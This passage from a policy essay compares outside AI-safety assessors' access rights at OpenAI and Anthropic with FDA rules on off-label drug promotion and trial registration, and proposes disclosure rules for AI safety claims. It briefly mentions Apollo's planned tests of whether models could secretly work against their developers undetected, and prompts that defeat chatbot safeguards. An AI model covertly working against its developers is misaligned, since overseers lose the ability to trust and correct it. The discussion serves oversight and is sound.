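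Some of OpenAI's terms expose people who know about a problem, though confidentiality can also protect them. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee approaches the assessors without OpenAI's pre-approval, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to volunteer under these terms.

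Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, argues that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. She also complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, who would speak more candidly than they would under company supervision.

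### Terms that let an assessor disagree in public

The most important term in an outside assessor's agreement is the right to publish conclusions without the developer's permission, because otherwise the developer can block public disagreement. METR has this right at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce have it at OpenAI within the limits of their agreements. SecureBio does not have it yet, but Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

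The next most important safeguard is the reviewer's right to say that something is missing. Narrow redaction rules help, but METR published its disagreement over the August report even though Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR could do this because it controlled its own conclusion and could tell readers whether a redaction mattered. Under those terms, a developer that cuts the evidence behind a warning has to expect the reviewer to say that it has seen supporting evidence it can't show. Readers can't check that evidence, and the proposed rule for NeurIPS papers would give such a claim less weight, but the claim is still enough to make regulators and journalists ask questions.

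An assessor also needs to be able to say what it did not see, so that a developer cannot present a narrow review as a general endorsement. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved and refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the assessor's agreement with the developer.

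Apollo used that freedom within three weeks. It had planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. By 4 December, it was saying publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the work, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that the company had reduced the job to "one part of one model's training". The pilot may now end without a definite answer, but OpenAI will find it hard to present an inconclusive report as one that found no problems.

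These rights make a refusal visible, but they don't give an assessor more access. The developer can still choose bad publicity over opening its files, and it can decline to invite the same assessor back. Transluce, for example, hopes to do a larger assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details, so Transluce has to write its first report while negotiating the next assessment. A developer could remove this pressure on the assessor by committing to the follow-up, and its minimum access, before the first report is due.

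## How medical-promotion rules differ from research publication

A developer that publishes a safety report also sells the model the report describes. Drug companies have the same conflict of interest when they tell doctors about research on their own products, and American law has long regulated what they say. The rules exist mainly to stop sellers from misleading people, which takes different measures from keeping dangerous knowledge away from attackers. Some of them still resemble selective release, because they direct information to chosen readers and attach conditions to it.

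### What a doctor may do and a seller may not say

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each medicine or device for particular uses. Using one for any other purpose, such as prescribing an epilepsy drug for migraine, is called off-label use. The FDA generally leaves this choice to doctors, but it can still create legal risk for the manufacturer. Klasmeier (2023) explains in *FDA Medical Communications and Intended Use* that prosecutors may see widespread off-label use as a sign that the company encouraged it.

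The law indirectly limits what companies say about their products. A company may not sell a product for an intended use that the FDA hasn't approved, and its claims about the product are evidence of what it intends. If a sales representative tells a doctor that an epilepsy drug prevents migraine, prosecutors can use the remark to argue that the company was selling the drug for an unapproved use. An independent university researcher can say the same thing in a lecture without breaking this rule, because she isn't selling the drug.

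The limit exists partly because evidence for one use doesn't show that a product is safe or effective for another. FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) gives the example of drugs for minor irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Many doctors believed these drugs would save lives. In a controlled trial, the drugs corrected the heartbeats, but patients who took them died at about two and a half times the rate of those who didn't.

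The other main reason is to keep companies running trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that promoting a new use would earn a company $200 million, and that a trial costs $50 million and has an even chance of success. If the company can promote the use only after a successful trial, running the trial earns it $50 million on average after costs. If it can promote the use straight away, it earns the $200 million without a trial, and running one would cost $50 million and might end the sales. A sensible company would then not run the trial, and nobody would find out whether the drug works for migraine.

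### The 1997 scheme

In 1997, Congress made a narrow exception. Section 401 of the FDA Modernization Act let manufacturers send out published research on an off-label use before FDA had approved that use. FDA's *Dissemination of Information on Unapproved/New Uses for Marketed Drugs, Biologics, and Devices* (1998) filled in the details, which became Part 99 of the agency's regulations. The scheme worked in six steps:

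1. The company chose a complete peer-reviewed article or reference book that described a clinical study. It could not shorten the text or enclose advertising.
2. Sixty days before sending anything, it gave FDA a copy, along with any other trial results it had on the new use, including unpublished ones, and reports of side effects.
3. FDA could refuse, make the company add balancing information, or write a statement of its own for the company to include.
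4. The company could send the package to only five kinds of recipient: health practitioners, managers of prescription-drug plans, health insurers, group health plans, and federal or state agencies.
5. The company had to apply for approval of the new use. If it hadn't already applied, it had six months when the necessary studies were complete and normally three years when they weren't.
6. Every six months, it told FDA which articles it had sent and to which kinds of recipient. It also had to report new data on the use, and FDA could order it to stop and to correct what it had sent.

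Each package carried a prominent notice that FDA had not approved the use. Where relevant, the company also had to disclose that it was paying for the mailing, who had funded the study, which authors had financial ties to the company, and whether an approved treatment existed. The company enclosed the official labelling and a list of other published studies for and against the new use. FDA could treat a package as misleading if it contained only favourable publications when unfavourable ones existed.

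The duty to seek approval had two exceptions, according to the statute's text on LSU Law's site. A company could ask FDA to excuse it if the studies would cost too much for the likely return, or if they would be unethical, for example by denying patients a treatment that had become standard care. If FDA didn't answer within 60 days, the company could go ahead, but FDA could withdraw that permission later.

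The scheme therefore had three tiers. The FDA saw the unpublished evidence, five kinds of recipient got a published article with added context, and patients got nothing directly from the company. But anyone could find the article in a medical library, and doctors had not promised to keep it from patients. A doctor who asked the company about an off-label use could also get an answer outside the scheme.

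FDA received more than 50 comments on its draft rule. Some commenters thought it would encourage doctors to use untested treatments and discourage companies from running trials, while others called it paternalistic and cumbersome. FDA hoped the rule would lead to more research. The rule was sensible in principle, because a company that wanted to talk about a new use had to help find out whether the use was safe and effective.

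### How the courts treated it

The Washington Legal Foundation had already challenged FDA's earlier guidance on journal reprints as a restriction on speech, and in July 1998 a federal judge in Washington barred the agency from enforcing it. A year later he ruled that section 401 was unconstitutional too. He called the duty to seek approval "a kind of constitutional blackmail", because a company had to give something up before it could share truthful research.

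On appeal, FDA's lawyers said that section 401 was a safe harbour and did not itself forbid anything. They said that if a company followed its steps, FDA would not use the mailing against it. The foundation agreed that this left nothing in dispute. In 2000 the appeal court set aside the rulings against the scheme without deciding whether the Constitution allowed it.

Section 401 expired on 30 September 2006. In 2009 FDA replaced it with guidance that still relied on peer-reviewed articles and kept many of the disclosures, but dropped the requirements to submit material in advance and to seek approval. The most demanding requirements had therefore ended before the best-known ruling on off-label speech.

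Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, was convicted after promoting Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug, for other conditions such as fibromyalgia. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York overturned his conviction by two votes to one. It held that the government could not prosecute a company or its representatives merely for truthful speech promoting the lawful off-label use of an approved drug.

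In 2015, a judge in the same region relied on *Caronia* to protect the drug maker Amarin, which wanted to tell doctors about trial results for its fish-oil drug Vascepa. The FDA settled the following year. Neither ruling protected false or misleading claims or bound courts in other parts of the country.

In *United States v. Facteau*, in December 2023, the appeal court in Boston upheld the convictions of two former executives and accepted that speech can be evidence of an intended use. The executives had sold a device that FDA had cleared for keeping sinuses open and moistening them with saline. Prosecutors said the executives intended doctors to use it to deliver a steroid, and pointed to the device's design and to what the company had told doctors. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025) calls the decision largely favourable to FDA, which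 cited it heavily in a defence of its policy in January 2025.

The government has a stronger case when it uses a company's statements as evidence of an unlawful sale than when the statements are the whole offence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Revised Payor Communications Draft Guidance to Formally Include Devices* (2026) describes a trend in the case law towards limiting FDA's reliance on truthful speech alone. Officials now have good reason to ask sellers for more information instead of forbidding them to speak.

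### The January 2025 guidance

The FDA's current guidance covers companies that approach doctors and other health professionals who treat individual patients. A company can share journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and material from digital medical references, and it can add its own presentation if it also provides the source.

The research must be "scientifically sound", meaning it meets accepted standards for that type of study. Researchers should state in advance what they are testing and account for possible bias. Randomised, double-blind trials are usually the most rigorous, but some observational studies and trials without a comparison group can qualify. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses*, FDA dropped the draft's requirement that studies also be "clinically relevant", which companies had found subjective.

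FDA thinks a company shouldn't send out a study that is too flawed to interpret, even with a full list of its flaws. The company should also check before each mailing whether later research has refuted the study, and take down any online copy if the journal retracts the article.

The disclosures resemble those of 1997. The company should state that FDA has not approved the use and that nobody has established its safety and effectiveness. It should list the approved uses and the serious risks, provide the official labelling, and name any authors it employed or paid. It should also describe the study's design and limitations, and cite other sound studies that reached conflicting conclusions, if the article leaves these out.

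The FDA estimated that 747 drug companies might each send out 30 such communications a year, and that the disclosures would take them about 56,000 hours in total. Boilerplate warnings take minutes, but 73% of the total time would go to describing studies, their limits and the conflicting evidence. Doing this fairly requires someone who has read the evidence.

FDA also wants companies to keep this material apart from advertising, with separate web pages, emails and areas of a conference booth. A company's own presentation should not use jingles, celebrity endorsements or emotional images such as "a basket of puppies". FDA cites research showing that marketing techniques influence even highly educated doctors, regardless of how good the information is.

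| | Section 401 | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the research | Health practitioners, managers of drug plans, insurers, group health plans and government agencies | Health professionals who treat individual patients |
| What FDA sees first | The article and the company's other evidence, 60 days ahead | Nothing |
| Evidence on the other side | A list of published studies, plus anything FDA adds | Conflicting conclusions from other sound studies |
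| Duty to seek approval | Yes, with two exceptions | No |
| Protection for the company | A promise in the statute | A statement of FDA's policy, which does not bind the agency |

If a company follows the guidance, FDA does not intend to treat the communication "standing alone" as evidence of a new intended use. Knowing that doctors already prescribe the product off-label does not by itself change this. But if the company sends out an article that follows the guidance while its sales staff promote the same use, FDA can still act on what the staff said.

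The guidance is probably in force, but FDA has not made this clear. In January 2025, FDA said companies should wait to follow the guidance until the White House budget office had approved its disclosure requests, and promised to announce the approval. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Announcement of Office of Management and Budget Approvals* (2025), published that September, lists approvals under the two relevant reference numbers and includes the guidance's docket, but does not name the guidance. In March 2026, FDA still described the guidance on its web page as "not for current implementation". Three months later, it cited the guidance in another document without that warning.

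That document was FDA's *Drug and Device Manufacturer Communications With Payors, Formulary Committees, and Similar Entities* (2026), a draft about what companies can tell insurers and the committees that decide which medicines a health plan covers. Companies can tell these readers about products that FDA hasn't approved for any use, because insurers have to plan their budgets well ahead. FDA calls them "a sophisticated audience" with the expertise, money and motivation to examine a company's claims. The company must update them if, for example, the product later fails its main trial.

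### What the published trials left out

These disclosures give readers context for the research a company sends out, but they do much less to address research it never published. FDA's guidance cites systematic reviews showing that studies funded by a manufacturer tend to favour its product. The best-known evidence on what happens to unfavourable studies comes from research on antidepressants.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the FDA's reviews of the same trials. Companies had sent the FDA the results of 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, to support their applications for approval.

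| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published antidepressant trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, whereas FDA reviewers had judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective on average than the full set of trials did, though the drugs still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues included every trial.

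Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Either way, doctors made decisions based on a distorted view of the evidence. Peer review of each article could not have corrected this, because a reviewer can't see a trial that nobody wrote up.

The study was possible only because the FDA held a nearly complete set of results. Nobody could do the same study of AI safety tests today, because no outside body receives the results of every test that developers run.

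### Making companies report every trial

Lawmakers and journals responded by making trials public before their results were known. The 1997 Act also required a public register of trials for serious diseases, which became ClinicalTrials.gov. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. This gave companies a strong reason to register, since they couldn't know in advance which trials they would want to publish.

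The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires the organisation responsible for most trials of FDA-regulated products beyond the earliest stage to register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must normally post a summary of the results, good or bad, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A company seeking approval can delay posting, generally by no more than two years. Breaking these rules can cost $10,000 a day or more.

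Enforcement of the legal requirement to report clinical trial results was weak for years. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials with results due and found that only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The FDA did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021. Outsiders could still count the missing results, because the register listed the trials.

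Reporting seems to have improved. In 2022, Turner and other researchers published a similar study of 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive, compared with about a tenth of such trials for the older drugs. Published articles exaggerated the benefit by about half as much as they had for the older drugs. The new laws, the journals' policy and public criticism after 2008 could all have contributed.

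### Misleading claims and dangerous truths

Medical-promotion rules and limits on hazardous research both decide who gets what information, but they differ in nearly every other way.

| | Promoting a medicine | Publishing a hazardous finding |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule must cover | The seller and people who speak for it | Anyone who has the finding |
| The main fear | A doctor believes something false or exaggerated | An attacker learns something true |
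| Why some readers get it first | They are competent to judge it | They are trustworthy, and some can fix the problem |
| The usual remedy | Add context | Withhold detail |
| If a reader passes it on | The context may get lost | The restriction may fail completely |

The first difference is that medical-promotion rules depend on who shares the research. A researcher can present a study of an off-label use in the main programme of a medical conference. If the drug's manufacturer hands out the same study at its booth, FDA's recommendations apply, because the company has chosen the study and has a product to sell. Who shares the research matters much less for a hazardous finding. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous are equally useful to an attacker whether they come from a company, a student or a government laboratory.

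Selecting readers for competence also produces a different list from selecting them for trustworthiness. An expert virologist is an ideal reader of a disputed drug trial but could be the worst possible reader of a dangerous protocol. A hospital administrator may be completely trustworthy but unable to judge either document. A journal reprint can safely go to hundreds of thousands of doctors, but that is far too many people to keep a secret.

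Disclosing more detail can reduce harm in drug promotion but increase it in AI research. If a company overstates how well a drug prevents migraine, telling doctors about the study's small sample and the contrary results makes the claim safer. If a paper describes a prompt that defeats chatbots' safeguards, an attacker could learn from the same kinds of detail which chatbots to avoid and which version of the prompt works best.

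Medical-promotion rules depend partly on American law giving commercial speech less protection than most other speech. A rule that stopped university scientists from publishing a hazardous finding would face a much higher legal barrier, the presumption against prior restraint.

### Analysis: what AI developers could borrow

Medical law does not cover claims about the safety of AI models, so it applies to them only by analogy. The closest match to drug promotion is a developer's claim that its own model is safe enough to use. Like a drug company, the developer profits if people believe the claim, holds most of the evidence and can choose which tests to mention.

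A register of tests would probably help most. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. A developer that runs five independent versions of the test has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, and could publish only that result. If it had to register all five versions beforehand and report every score, readers would see the failures too.

Developers run small tests constantly, so registering all of them would produce a lot of paperwork. A register could cover only the tests that developers plan to use when deciding whether to release a model. The deadline for reporting results would also have to be shorter than the year that drug trials get, because a model may be out of date by then. Someone would have to enforce the rules, since many drug trials went unreported even under a law with heavy fines.

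A rule requiring disclosure beside the claim would be easier to introduce. A developer announcing that its model gives novices no meaningful help with pathogens could state in the same place who ran the test, who paid them, which safeguards were on and whether any other sound test had produced a conflicting result. If such a rule had applied to Anthropic's August risk report, a summary of its conclusions on automated research would have had to mention METR's disagreement. The FDA's advice to keep evidence separate from advertising would also suit launch announcements, which often include a safety score among the reasons to buy.

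Under the Californian and European AI laws, a report can still omit a test that went badly. A submission rule like Section 401's would fill this gap, because a regulator could ask for every test relevant to the claim, including those the developer had decided not to write up.

The duty to seek approval is harder to apply to AI, because the United States has no general approval process for AI models. To preserve the useful part of the 1997 bargain, a developer could instead promise an independent test within, say, three months of making a safety claim, and withdraw the claim if the test didn't happen.

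None of these measures would make a hazardous finding safe to publish. Requiring accuracy and completeness would only give readers better instructions for causing harm. The 2025 guidance would fail most obviously, because it encourages companies to send professionals the full article.

Many safety reports need both kinds of rule. Suppose a developer runs six tests of a model's ability to help with pathogens, and the model does worryingly well on one. A rule on hazards could let the developer withhold that test's questions and answers, but a rule on promotion should still require it to report that it ran six tests and that one had a worrying result.

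Sometimes even the bad result is hazardous, because it shows attackers which model to try. The developer could then give the result to a regulator and leave it out of the public report, but should also have to drop the public claim that the model is safe. Keeping the result secret doesn't make the model safer, just as a drug company can't make a drug safer by keeping an unfavourable trial secret.
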